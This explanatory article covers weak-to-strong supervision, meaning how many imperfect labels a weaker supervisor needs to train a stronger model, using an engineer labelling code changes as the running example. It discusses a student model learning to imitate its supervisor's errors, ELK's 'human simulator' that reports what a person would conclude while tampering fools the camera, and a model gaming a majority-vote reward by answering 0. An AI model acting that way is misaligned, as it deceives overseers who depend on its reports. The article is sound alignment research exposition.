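# How many examples are enough when a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model

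## The problem: a supervisor who knows less than the model

Weak-to-strong supervision means training a capable AI model on the judgements of a person or smaller model that understands the task less well. Suppose an engineer wants a language model to flag dangerous changes to a company's software. The engineer reads 50 changes and labels each one safe or unsafe, but gets some wrong, such as a change that looks tidy but opens a security hole. The model has processed far more code than any engineer and could in principle catch such holes. The engineer wants it to judge safety as well as it can, but has only these 50 imperfect labels to train it with.

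*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives a larger example, in which a model writes a million lines of extremely complicated code and human reviewers cannot reliably tell whether it follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents the same worry as more immediate, since models already write vast amounts of code.

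### Labels and how a model learns from them

A label is the answer that goes with an example, here "safe" or "unsafe". The ground truth is the correct answer. The engineer is the weak supervisor, and each of the 50 marks is a weak label, which may differ from the ground truth. If the company instead pays two security specialists to spend a day on one change, it gets a trusted label, which is expensive but reliable enough to treat as correct. The model that learns from the labels is the strong student, and the rule the engineer wants it to follow ("is this change safe?") is the intended concept.

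With in-context learning, a developer puts the 50 labelled examples in the prompt, ahead of the new case, and the model learns the task from them without any change to its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Supervised fine-tuning changes the weights so that the labelled answer to each example becomes more probable. Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but it works from scores. The model produces its own answer, the answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

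When the scores come from human judgement, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human labellers compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they preferred, and the assistant is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The labellers' mistakes therefore affect the assistant indirectly, through what the reward model learns from them.

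### Elicitation and teaching

Labels can elicit an ability, which means bringing out one that the model already has from pretraining (the long first phase of training on huge amounts of text). They can also teach the model something it lacks. Here, a model "knows" something if its weights hold information that can yield the right answers, whether or not it gives them when asked.

Burns and colleagues hoped that a weaker supervisor could elicit abilities the stronger model already has. They reasoned that a model that can write complicated code should also be able to tell whether the code does what the user asked, so flawed labels would only need to draw out that ability. The engineer's prospects depend heavily on this, because fifty labels are far too few to teach a model software security, and a supervisor cannot teach what they do not know.

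Telling the two jobs apart from the outside is hard. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and an absent one can produce identical scores before any fine-tuning, and that accuracy can rise with more data in both cases. They propose to measure how much usable information training moves from the labels into the weights. Their quantity compares two sums of the model's loss, a number that is high when the model gave the correct label a low probability:

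EDL = (total loss on the n training labels, each taken just before the model trains on it) − n × (average loss of the finished model on fresh examples)

If the labels are random, the result is close to zero because they don't help with new examples. At the other extreme, a single example can remove much of the uncertainty about which rule produced the data, so a set of 50 labels is worth considering.

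The choice of training method does not determine whether the labels teach the model something new or draw out what it can already do. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning on good enough demonstrations can transmit behaviour the model would never have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only amplify existing behaviour.

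*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence for elicitation. It reports weak-to-strong training on hundreds of checkpoints, versions saved partway through pretraining, from the open model families Pythia and OLMo. Students surpassed their supervisors only when they came from later checkpoints, and the transition was fairly sharp. In the paper's mathematical model of a hard task, a student that starts from random weights fails even with correct labels. The checkpoint results fit the idea that the labels draw on something pretraining supplied, but later checkpoints are better in many ways at once, so the timing alone does not show which improvement mattered.

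### Random and systematic errors

Suppose eight of the engineer's 50 labels are wrong. If they were slips of the finger, the errors are random, and nothing about the code predicts which labels are wrong. If the engineer approved every change that came with a long, confident comment, the errors are systematic, and a student could learn the pattern. Burns and colleagues stress that a weak model's errors depend on the example in this way, which makes them much harder to deal with than errors spread evenly over the data.

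Two supervisors with the same error rate can therefore do very different amounts of harm. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for linear students and squared error. They split the supervisor's error into a part that the student is able to represent and a part that it is not. The student inherits the first part in full and filters out the second, so that

student's error = error the student would have with correct labels + inherited part of the supervisor's error

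In two constructed cases, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student ends up with an error of 3 in the first and 6 in the second. The cases differ only in whether the supervisor's largest error lies in a direction that the student can represent.

The theorem does not cover ordinary fine-tuning of language models, which is not linear. It still suggests a concern about strong students, because a more capable model can represent more of its supervisor's mistakes. Experiments are needed to test whether it actually learns them.

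### The stand-in experiment

The real problem is hard to study directly because researchers can't score the stronger model's answers if nobody can tell which are right. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, instead put a small model in the human's place and used tasks for which the experimenters had the correct answers.

1. Split a dataset in half. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on the correct labels of the first half. This is the weak supervisor.
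2. Let the weak supervisor label the second half, and fine-tune a large pretrained model on those labels. This is the strong student. It gets no correct labels in fine-tuning, only the supervisor's guesses, in the form of probabilities.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. This is the strong ceiling, a measure of what the large model can do with good supervision.

All three models then take the same test, which the experimenters mark against the ground truth. The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

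PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, one that matches its supervisor has 0, and one that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, points out that a student who learns to predict the supervisor's labels perfectly also copies every flaw and gets a PGR of 0. Good results therefore depend on the student being somewhat bad at predicting those labels, even though that is the task it is trained on.

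Because PGR is a ratio, it is sensitive to noise when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. If the supervisor scores 88% and the ceiling is 90%, one point of noise in the student's score moves the PGR by 0.5. More important here, PGR does not distinguish mistakes the student copied from the supervisor from new ones. In the worked example, the supervisor gets 40 of 100 test cases wrong and the student gets 25 wrong. The PGR is 0.5 whether those 25 are all copies of the supervisor's mistakes or all new mistakes on cases the supervisor got right.

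### What the experiments found, in 2023 and since

In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, and the students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap between that supervisor and GPT-4 trained on correct labels. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but more than 40% in some pairs of similar size. On reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train assistants, students usually recovered only about 10% and almost never more than 20%. The team concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to models beyond human ability without further work.

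EleutherAI later repeated the basic experiment with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B, and found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets with a gap to recover.

The reward-modelling figure is out of date. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), the best of several methods for training reward models on weak labels matched, on average, a strong model trained on correct labels when the test data came from the same source as the training data. On preference data from a different source, it fell 5.45 points short of a model trained on correct labels from that source. Some of that shortfall comes from the change of source, because a student trained on correct labels from the original source also loses accuracy on the new one.

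*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports an even larger jump. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat-preference task, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supervising a 4-billion-parameter one, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method also recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. But when the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training infrastructure, the gain was half a point, within the noise. The agents had another advantage that the engineer lacks, because they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a PGR, which takes correct answers to compute.

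A more basic difference from the case of the engineer with 50 code changes is that the 2023 experiments had plenty of weak labels. Each chess student trained on 50,000 of them.

### Two rules that fit the same labels

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives a clear account of why a student might copy its supervisor even when it has the means to do better. In its main example, an AI runs the security of a vault that holds a diamond. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people judge the plans by watching the predicted video. Some plans would let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera, so that the video looks fine. The AI must take the tampering into account to predict the video, but a person watching the video would miss it.

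The developers train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "is the diamond still there?" from the AI's internal picture of events, using human answers as labels. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator translates what the AI's internal picture contains about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as the answer. The two give the same answers in simple situations that people can label with confidence, but different answers when the video would fool a person.

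The engineer's model could likewise learn either of two rules. The intended concept is "is this change safe?", and supervisor imitation is "would this engineer call it safe?" If all 50 labels are correct, both rules fit them perfectly, so the labels don't favour either one. If the labels contain a mistake that follows the engineer's habits, imitation fits better because only imitation predicts the mistake. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues regard the simulator, which follows the imitation rule, as in some sense the correct solution to the training problem as the developers posed it. However, they mostly set labelling mistakes aside because the simulator could emerge even from perfect data.

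The students in the experiments did beat their supervisors, and EleutherAI suggests a Bayesian explanation. The labels favour the supervisor's rule of thumb, but the student starts training with a stronger prior preference for the truth. This fits the results, although it may not carry over to human supervisors. Burns and colleagues warn that their students had never practised predicting the errors of small models, whereas models trained on human writing are likely to be very good at predicting what people think and say. Imitation may therefore be much easier to learn when the supervisor is a person.

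### Does scarcity help or hurt?

On the Bayesian reading, a small set of labels seems to protect against imitation. Suppose the student begins with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the intended concept over imitation of the engineer, and each mistake that fits the engineer's habits shifts the odds tenfold towards imitation. After three such mistakes the two rules are equally likely, and after a fourth imitation is more likely. If 2% of the labels are wrong in this way, a set of 50 contains one such mistake on average, and a set of 500 contains ten. Real training does not follow Bayes' rule exactly, but Burns and colleagues likewise note that with infinite data, simply fitting the weak labels should lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

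Christiano and colleagues also argue that the error rate a developer can tolerate depends on how many examples training needs. If 10,000 examples are enough to train the honest reporter, any error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable. If the student needs only 50 examples, the rate need only be well below 1 in 50, which an engineer might achieve by checking each label carefully. They add that whatever makes the student learn so quickly must not itself favour the simulator.

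The opposite expectation is just as easy to defend. Each mistake carries more weight in a small set, since one wrong label is 2% of a set of 50 but 0.02% of a set of 5,000. Small sets can also make random errors look systematic. If only four of the 50 changes touch the login code, and the engineer mislabels three of them by accident, the labels will seem to follow a rule about login code. In a set of 5,000, about 400 changes would touch the login code. Accidental errors at the usual rate would leave most of those labels correct, so the false rule would have little support.

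The first argument is about systematic errors, which accumulate as labels are added, and the second is about random errors, which average out. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) find that, in a single linear model, too few weak labels carry too little signal and too many pass on the teacher's noise. An engineer with a fixed budget faces the same tension when choosing between a few trusted labels and many weak ones.

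## First step: testing how few examples bring out what the model already knows

The engineer with 50 doubtful labels should first test how much the model can do without them. If it already recognises dangerous changes when asked, the labels only need to define details such as what counts as "unsafe", and a few may be enough. If it can't recognise them, 50 labels are too few to teach it to.

### Running the test

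The engineer compares one model with itself under growing amounts of supervision:

1. Describe the task in words, give no examples, and record the model's accuracy on a set of test cases.
2. Add a handful of labelled examples to the prompt, perhaps 5 and then 16, and run the same test cases again.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on 8 examples, another copy on 32, another on 128, and so on until the labels run out.
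4. Plot accuracy against the number of examples, with prompting and fine-tuning on the same chart.

The description should stay in place in the later steps. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) reversed every label in a navigation task. Adding a sentence that explained the reversal raised accuracy considerably, even for models fine-tuned on the reversed labels.

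Each point on the chart needs several runs, because results from only a few examples depend heavily on which ones are chosen. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) drew ten different sets of examples for every size they tested and tried up to three wordings of the prompt.

The test cases need trusted labels, because if the engineer's own marks were the answer key, a model that imitated the engineer would score higher than one that judged safety correctly. Fifty trusted cases give only a rough estimate of accuracy, with a margin of error of about 11 points in either direction when accuracy is 80%. They are more useful for comparing versions of one model. Mosbach and colleagues found that 50 random test examples were enough to pick out the checkpoints of a fine-tuning run that generalised well, and that scores on those 50 had a correlation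 of 0.99 with scores on the full test set.

When even 50 trusted cases are too many to set aside, Bornschein and colleagues propose using every label twice. The model predicts each label before training on it, so the record of its predictions forms a learning curve without a separate test set. The first sum in the EDL formula works the same way. This method needs fewer trusted labels, but with weak labels it measures how well the model predicts the supervisor, so a student that picks up the engineer's habits will score well.

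### Reading the curve

A curve that starts high and stays flat suggests the model already had the ability. A flat curve at a middling level is harder to interpret, because there may have been too few examples to teach the model anything. When Bornschein and colleagues had Gemma-2 27B, an open model from Google, translate English into Kurdish, extra sentence pairs barely helped. They suspect the model was relying on skills from pretraining and that the examples were too few to add much.

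Fine-tuning may still teach a model a task when its accuracy stays low as examples are added to the prompt. In another of their tests, the model read strings of 20 zeros and ones and had to answer "even" or "odd" for each digit. With 300 examples in the prompt, Gemma-2 27B struggled to get 2% of the strings right. Fine-tuning on about 100 examples raised its accuracy to 100%.

*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) gives a theoretical interpretation of a gap in favour of fine-tuning. If all the examples fit in the prompt and the model's memory of the prompt retains them, fine-tuning has no extra information to work with, so any advantage it shows is a lower bound on what the model held in memory but failed to use. The gap therefore suggests that the model used the prompt poorly. It does not show whether the ability was already in the weights, because fine-tuning could have taught the model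 a procedure for the digits.

But fine-tuning did slightly worse than prompting when the models translated from low-resource languages into English, a task they already did well. The team guesses that changing the weights made the models' output less polished.

A curve that is still rising at 128 examples is the most ambiguous result, because both teaching and elicitation can produce it. The engineer then has to look at which mistakes are disappearing, as well as how many.

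### Five examples in the prompt

In 2023, Burns and colleagues ran a version of this test on seven of their language tasks, comparing no examples, five examples in the prompt, and full fine-tuning, all with correct labels. Small models did badly with prompts alone, but accuracy rose steeply with model size. For the largest models, five examples in the prompt rivalled fine-tuning on many of the tasks.

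When the five labels in the prompt came from a weak supervisor, accuracy fell, so the supervisor's quality still mattered. But the largest students still matched or beat students fine-tuned in the ordinary way on weak labels.

Burns and colleagues cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from this result. The pretraining data probably contained simple science questions much like those in one of their datasets, along with people's answers. Prompting may work especially well when it only has to remind the model of something it has seen, and they conjectured that this leak inflated the results of prompting more than those of fine-tuning. A model that knows more than any person would have abilities that nobody had written down, so a prompt could not bring them out by reminding the model of text it had seen.

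One of their side experiments suggests that weak labels can still work without such a leak. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise models pretrained only on unlabelled images, so the pretraining had never included the answers. These models became substantially more accurate than AlexNet.

### Prompting and fine-tuning on equal terms

The engineer could use the same 50 labels in a prompt or for fine-tuning. Early studies tended to find that prompting worked better on unfamiliar cases, but many had compared prompting of very large models with fine-tuning of small ones. Mosbach and colleagues tested both methods with the same 16 examples on the same models, which had 125 million to 30 billion parameters. The two methods did about equally well, and the results of both varied a lot from run to run. One test set was designed to catch models that judge whether one sentence follows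 from another by counting shared words. The larger fine-tuned models often did as well on it as on ordinary cases, so training on a few examples had not necessarily made them rely on that shortcut.

Later comparisons used newer models and kept pretraining knowledge from leaking into the results. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and asked questions that required reversing or combining them. The model usually did better with the facts in its prompt than when fine-tuned on them. In one dataset about fictional celebrities, the fine-tuned model scored near zero when it had to name a celebrity from a description, while a model with the same sentences in its prompt scored close to perfect. The researchers closed the gap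 by having a model draw inferences from the facts in its prompt and adding those inferences to the fine-tuning data.

These were facts to learn, however, not labels for a skill. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, tested pattern learning with artificial languages that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. They gave 18 open models between 1 and 1,024 strings from a language and checked whether the models assigned higher probability to valid strings than to strings with small grammatical errors. Fine-tuning did better than prompting on new strings from the same language, and the two methods tied on strings from different languages. Prompting results also depended much more on the choice of model, and even on which symbols made up the language. Ghosh and colleagues attributed much of the earlier disagreement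 to unequal conditions, such as giving one method more examples or stopping fine-tuning after one pass through the data.

An engineer does not have to choose. Bornschein and colleagues also fine-tuned models on prompts that themselves contained labelled examples, and kept examples in the prompt afterwards. They compared all three approaches on 23 reasoning tasks, with the following average accuracies:

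| Method | 2B model, 30 examples | 2B model, about 150 | 27B model, 30 examples | 27B model, about 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.2% | 37.6% | 64.6% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 27.3% | 50.7% | 62.6% | 72.6% |
| Both | 55.3% | 67.5% | 72.3% | 81.8% |

The extra 120 examples barely improved prompting, but they let fine-tuning overtake it. With 50 labels, the engineer is probably near the point where the two methods perform about equally well, and combining them looks like the best option there. These results used only correct labels, though, and wrong labels could expose a weakness in the combined method. According to *Contrast Matters* (2026), models that always train with very similar examples in the prompt become more prone to copy labels from it. If the nearest example is a change that the engineer wrongly approved, the student could copy the approval. Models trained with random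 examples instead gain little from a relevant one. Mixing similar and dissimilar examples avoided both problems.

### A thousand examples and the superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known case for small training sets is *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. Most of these examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the team wrote many of the rest. Crowd workers compared the fine-tuned model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of another OpenAI model, trained with human feedback, in 65%.

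The team used this to argue for what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. In one small result that fits the idea well, the model could already hold a conversation without any sample dialogues, and adding 30 of them greatly improved it.

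The 1,000 answers differed from the engineer's labels because Zhou and colleagues had selected them for quality. When they trained a smaller model on unfiltered answers, its helpfulness fell by half a point on a six-point scale. Their result with the selected answers therefore gives no reason to expect the same from 1,000 careless ones.

A more basic objection is to how they measured success. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on the LIMA data and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. On a mathematics test, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the other 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o judged the LIMA copy's answers better in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics copy's in only 0.24%, preferring polished answers even when they were wrong. A weak supervisor who can't check the answers may likewise see quality level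 off early and wrongly conclude that the model can't do any better.

Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the mistakes by type. Formatting errors largely disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full 7,500. Overall accuracy followed a power law, so raising it by a given proportion always took the same multiple of the data. The researchers took this as evidence that fine-tuning adds real ability. The split between formatting and reasoning is convincing, but the conclusion is less so, because it could also take thousands of examples to reliably bring out a reasoning skill the model already had.

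*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found a similar divide. It counted as superficial whatever a model could gain from changing only its final layer. That was enough for safe and non-toxic answers, but it left a gap in mathematics and truthfulness. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also accepts that much of alignment is a matter of style, but argues that reasoning may involve more than style.

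Much of this dispute comes from the vagueness of "knowledge" and "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace both words with a length:

C(task at score δ | model) = length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on the task when it can use the model's weights

The program might contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a small change to the weights. On this definition, the hypothesis is that with a pretrained model, many tasks need only a short program where they would otherwise need a very long one. Nobody can compute the exact length of the shortest program, but any program that works gives an upper limit.

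Some of the limits are very low. On school mathematics problems, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% with no help. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer ones added little. This answers part of the criticism, because a tiny addition can give most of the improvement even if the curve keeps rising slowly. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found that training only the final layer produced programs that were neither short nor accurate, so failures in the final-layer test are weak evidence about what the model contains.

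But a short program can still take many labels to find. The measure counts only the finished program, not the search for it, which used a large training set and tried many settings. An engineer with 50 labels could miss a half-kilobyte prompt that would have worked.

The measure also shows why base models and finished assistants can behave differently. After only its first stage of pretraining, the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 needed about 6.2 gigabytes of additions to reach its best mathematics score. For the post-trained versions of the models, adding more than about a kilobyte made little difference. Post-training had included training data for the same tasks, which may explain part of the drop. Still, an engineer who uses a finished assistant will probably need fewer examples than the experiments on base models suggest.

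*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) tests the split between form and reasoning in the usual order of training, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. With a 1-billion-parameter model, a small amount of fine-tuning on form alone was enough to teach the format, and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning.

### Eight problems and reinforcement learning

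Reinforcement learning can reuse one label many times. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models, released in 2024, on sets of 8, 32, 64, 512 or 2,048 problems. The model writes eight answers to each problem, and a program gives each one 1 if its final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely. Each run had 496 updates of 64 problems, so each problem in the smallest set appeared eight times per update, and the program used just eight labels to score about 250,000 answers over the run.

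The researchers recorded the saturation step, the first update at which the average reward on the training problems reached 99% of its maximum. After that, the model can learn little more from those problems. With eight mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B saturated after 302 steps. By then its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, had risen by 29.7 points. Llama3.2-3B-Instruct saturated after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points.

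More problems hardly helped Qwen. At step 302, a run with 2,048 problems scored 2 points lower on MATH-500 than the run with eight. Llama needed at least 512 problems to generalise meaningfully. The subject also mattered. On graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data, Qwen too saturated sooner and needed more examples.

The clearest sign of elicitation is that labels from other subjects also raised the models' mathematics scores. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on eight science problems, its MATH-500 score rose by 25.3 points, most of the gain from training on eight mathematics problems. A larger Qwen model gained 21 points on MATH-500 from training on eight graph puzzles, which can't have taught it algebra.

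The experiment made eight examples look more effective than they would be for the engineer. The researchers chose the eight from problems that the model had solved at least once but not every time in 16 attempts, and balanced them by difficulty. Choosing them this way required an answer key for every candidate problem, so the researchers needed many more than eight labels. The Qwen models were also base models, whereas Llama had already been instruction-tuned, so part of Qwen's larger gain may have come from learning how to present an answer.

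The saturation step is also not a precise gauge. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B saturated at step 170, well before the math-specialized version, yet it gained at least as much on MATH-500 (32.1 points in the main results, 42.6 in the appendix). The math-specialized version transferred better to a set of hard science questions, where it gained 10.5 points and the general-purpose model gained 7.0.

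Rahman and colleagues then asked why Llama saturated so quickly. Llama's answers were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety, which they had expected to find, did not explain it. The models differed in what they call reasoning faithfulness, meaning whether the written steps support the final answer, as judged by another language model. On mathematics, far fewer of Llama's correct answers followed from the written steps, which suggests that it had memorised answers and attached reasoning that did not lead to them.

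Faithfulness alone did not separate the models that generalised well from those that generalised badly in every subject. In science, nearly all the models scored high, including those that generalised badly. Only a combined measure, the variety among faithful answers, identified the best model in all three subjects. This measure also depends on the judge. Two pairs of judge models agreed reasonably well, scoring 0.75 and 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but people checked only a small sample.

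### Wrong answers in the reward

In a separate test, the same researchers corrupted up to 90% of the labels in sets of 2,048 problems. They picked problems at random and replaced each correct answer with the wrong answer the student model gave most often, so that training rewarded that mistake.

With up to 30% of the labels wrong, most models did nearly as well as with clean labels. Qwen kept its gains on mathematics and science even when 70% of the labels were wrong. Llama got worse when 50% or more were wrong, and so did Qwen on the graph puzzles. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose at almost the same rate regardless of how many labels were wrong, so it learnt wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

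The 70% figure is not a reliable safety margin for the engineer. In mathematics, the wrong answers to different problems usually have nothing in common, so no simple rule produces them all. But if the only labels are "safe" and "unsafe" and 70% are flipped at random, the rule that best fits them is the opposite of the truth. The corrupted sets were also large, so the test does not show what a few wrong labels do in a set of eight.

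Removing the labels was usually worse. When the reward went to whichever answer the model gave most often, only the mathematics-trained Qwen models improved. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science for a while, then collapsed into answering 0 to every question, because identical answers always agree and so earn the reward. In one case, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams of sugar but still gave 0 as its final answer.

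Rahman and colleagues repaired Llama. They fine-tuned one copy of the base version on 43,500 mathematics problems with full reasoning written out and another on the same problems with only the final solutions. Before fine-tuning, they pretrained some copies further on about 52 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text. They then repeated the reinforcement learning separately with eight problems, with 70% of labels wrong, and with majority votes in place of labels.

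Training on reasoning examples raised faithfulness, delayed saturation and led to real gains with eight problems and with majority votes. Training on solutions alone did none of these, even after the extra pretraining. When 70% of the labels were wrong, the reasoning examples helped substantially only with the extra pretraining. That combination did best in all three tests.

This is good evidence that a model's preparation determines how much it can get from a few labels, because the researchers changed the preparation and the outcome changed with it. But the eight labels worked after the model had already trained on tens of thousands of reasoning examples, all checked for correct final answers. This gives the engineer a reason to choose a model with strong training in code rather than try to get more out of the 50 labels.

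### Telling elicitation from memorisation

If a few examples are bringing out an ability the model already has, its accuracy on new cases should rise along with its accuracy on the training examples. Labels from one part of the task should also help in another. If 30 labels on login code improve the model's judgement of database code, they have probably brought out an ability that extends beyond login code. If the model gets all 30 right within a few training steps but barely improves on new cases, it has more likely memorised the examples, and further training on the same 30 is unlikely to help.

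The engineer could also use the corruption test as a control, by training a second copy of the model with some of the labels swapped at random and comparing how quickly the two copies fit their training sets. A model that relies on its existing knowledge of security should fit the false labels more slowly. If both copies learn equally fast, as happened with Llama on mathematics, the model is memorizing labels whether or not they are true, and it will memorize the engineer's mistakes too.

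This control works only for random errors. A student that has learned the engineer's bias towards long, confident comments can repeat the mistake on new changes without having memorised any labels.

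## Finding what a handful of examples leaves undecided

Correct labels can still fit more than one rule. Suppose all 50 of the engineer's labels are right, but by chance every dangerous change in the set touches the login code and none of the safe ones does. The labels then fit both "Is this change dangerous?" and "Does this change touch the login code?" A student that learned the login rule would get every training example right but would approve a dangerous change to the database. Researchers call it underspecification when several rules fit the same examples equally well but give different answers on new cases.

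Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules, so some underspecification is unavoidable. The student's prior preference among those rules (its inductive bias) determines which one it learns. A model that knows a lot about security probably won't learn the login rule, but the engineer can't be sure of that, and some rival rules are much more plausible than the login rule.

### How many random examples separate two rules

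An example separates two rules only if they give different answers on it. If the rules disagree on a share d of all inputs and the engineer draws n examples at random, then

chance of at least one disambiguating example = 1 − (1 − d)^n

When the rules disagree on 5% of inputs, 16 examples include a disambiguating one with probability 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%. The engineer needs 59 examples to be 95% certain of having one. Rarer disagreements are much more expensive to catch:

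| Rules disagree on | Chance with 16 examples | Chance with 50 examples | Examples needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of inputs | 97% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 5% | 56% | 92% | 59 |
| 1% | 15% | 39% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 4.9% | 2,995 |

For small d, the last column is roughly 3/d.

The table assumes a single rival. If there are 1,000 rival rules and each disagrees with the intended concept on 5% of inputs, 50 correct labels would fail to rule out about 77 of them on average. Ruling out all 1,000 with over 95% probability takes at most 194 examples. Having a thousand times as many rivals therefore only about triples the number of examples needed, whereas making the disagreement 50 times rarer multiplies that number by about 50.

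These figures also hold only if the changes are drawn at random. If all 50 came from one team in one week, they might include no example that distinguishes between the rules, even rules that often give different answers elsewhere.

The labels on the disambiguating examples must also be correct, which is a serious problem when the rival rule is to imitate the engineer. If the engineer systematically misjudges 5% of changes, a set of 59 labelled changes has a 95% chance of including one where imitation and the intended concept give different answers. But the engineer's label on that change is wrong, so it is evidence for imitation, whereas a trusted label would be evidence against it.

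### Sixteen examples with two possible meanings

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) tested which features two GPT-3 models favour by default. Each prompt held 16 labelled examples, eight marked 1 and eight marked 0, chosen so that two features predicted the labels equally well. In one case, positive film reviews were marked 1 and negative restaurant reviews 0, so the label could stand for the sentiment or the subject. The researchers then gave the model 1,200 test items on which the two features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews, and counted how often its answers matched each feature.

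The original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002, a version trained to follow instructions, both strongly tended to use sentiment rather than alternatives such as the length of the review or its final punctuation mark. On tasks that involve a pair of texts, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the original GPT-3 tended to use shallow features like shared words, while text-davinci-002 tended to use the meaning. On toxic comments, neither model clearly tended to use one feature over another.

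The team then tried four ways to steer the models towards a chosen rule, which was either the standard rule the dataset was built for, such as toxicity, or an alternative based on a feature such as length. They replaced 0 and 1 with meaningful label words such as "negative" and "positive", put an instruction at the top of the prompt, added a short explanation to each example (the review ends with an exclamation mark, therefore the answer is 1), or swapped half of the 16 examples for ones that distinguish between the two rules. The table gives the share of test items on which the model followed the chosen rule.

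| Remedy | GPT-3, standard rule | GPT-3, alternative rule | Instruction-tuned, standard rule | Instruction-tuned, alternative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 46.9% | 59.1% | 30.5% |
| Label words | 51.4% | 62.5% | 66.2% | 54.9% |
| Instruction | 41.1% | 44.5% | 71.3% | 54.7% |
| Explanations | 53.9% | 61.2% | 66.0% | 64.3% |
| Disambiguating examples | 52.4% | 65.5% | 68.5% | 51.6% |

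The figures for the standard rule leave out sentiment, which the models already followed almost every time.

Disambiguating examples did surprisingly little to get the instruction-tuned model to follow the alternative rule. All 16 examples in the prompt fit the alternative, and eight contradicted the standard rule, but the model still followed the alternative only about half the time.

The averages also hide large differences between features. When the candidate rules for sentence pairs were meaning and genre, label words related to genre raised the instruction-tuned model's use of genre from 28.7% to 95.5%. When the alternative to meaning was sentence length, label words slightly reduced the model's use of length, and disambiguating examples raised it only from 27.3% to 40.1%. On reviews, the model kept following sentiment even when the instruction and half the examples pointed to punctuation.

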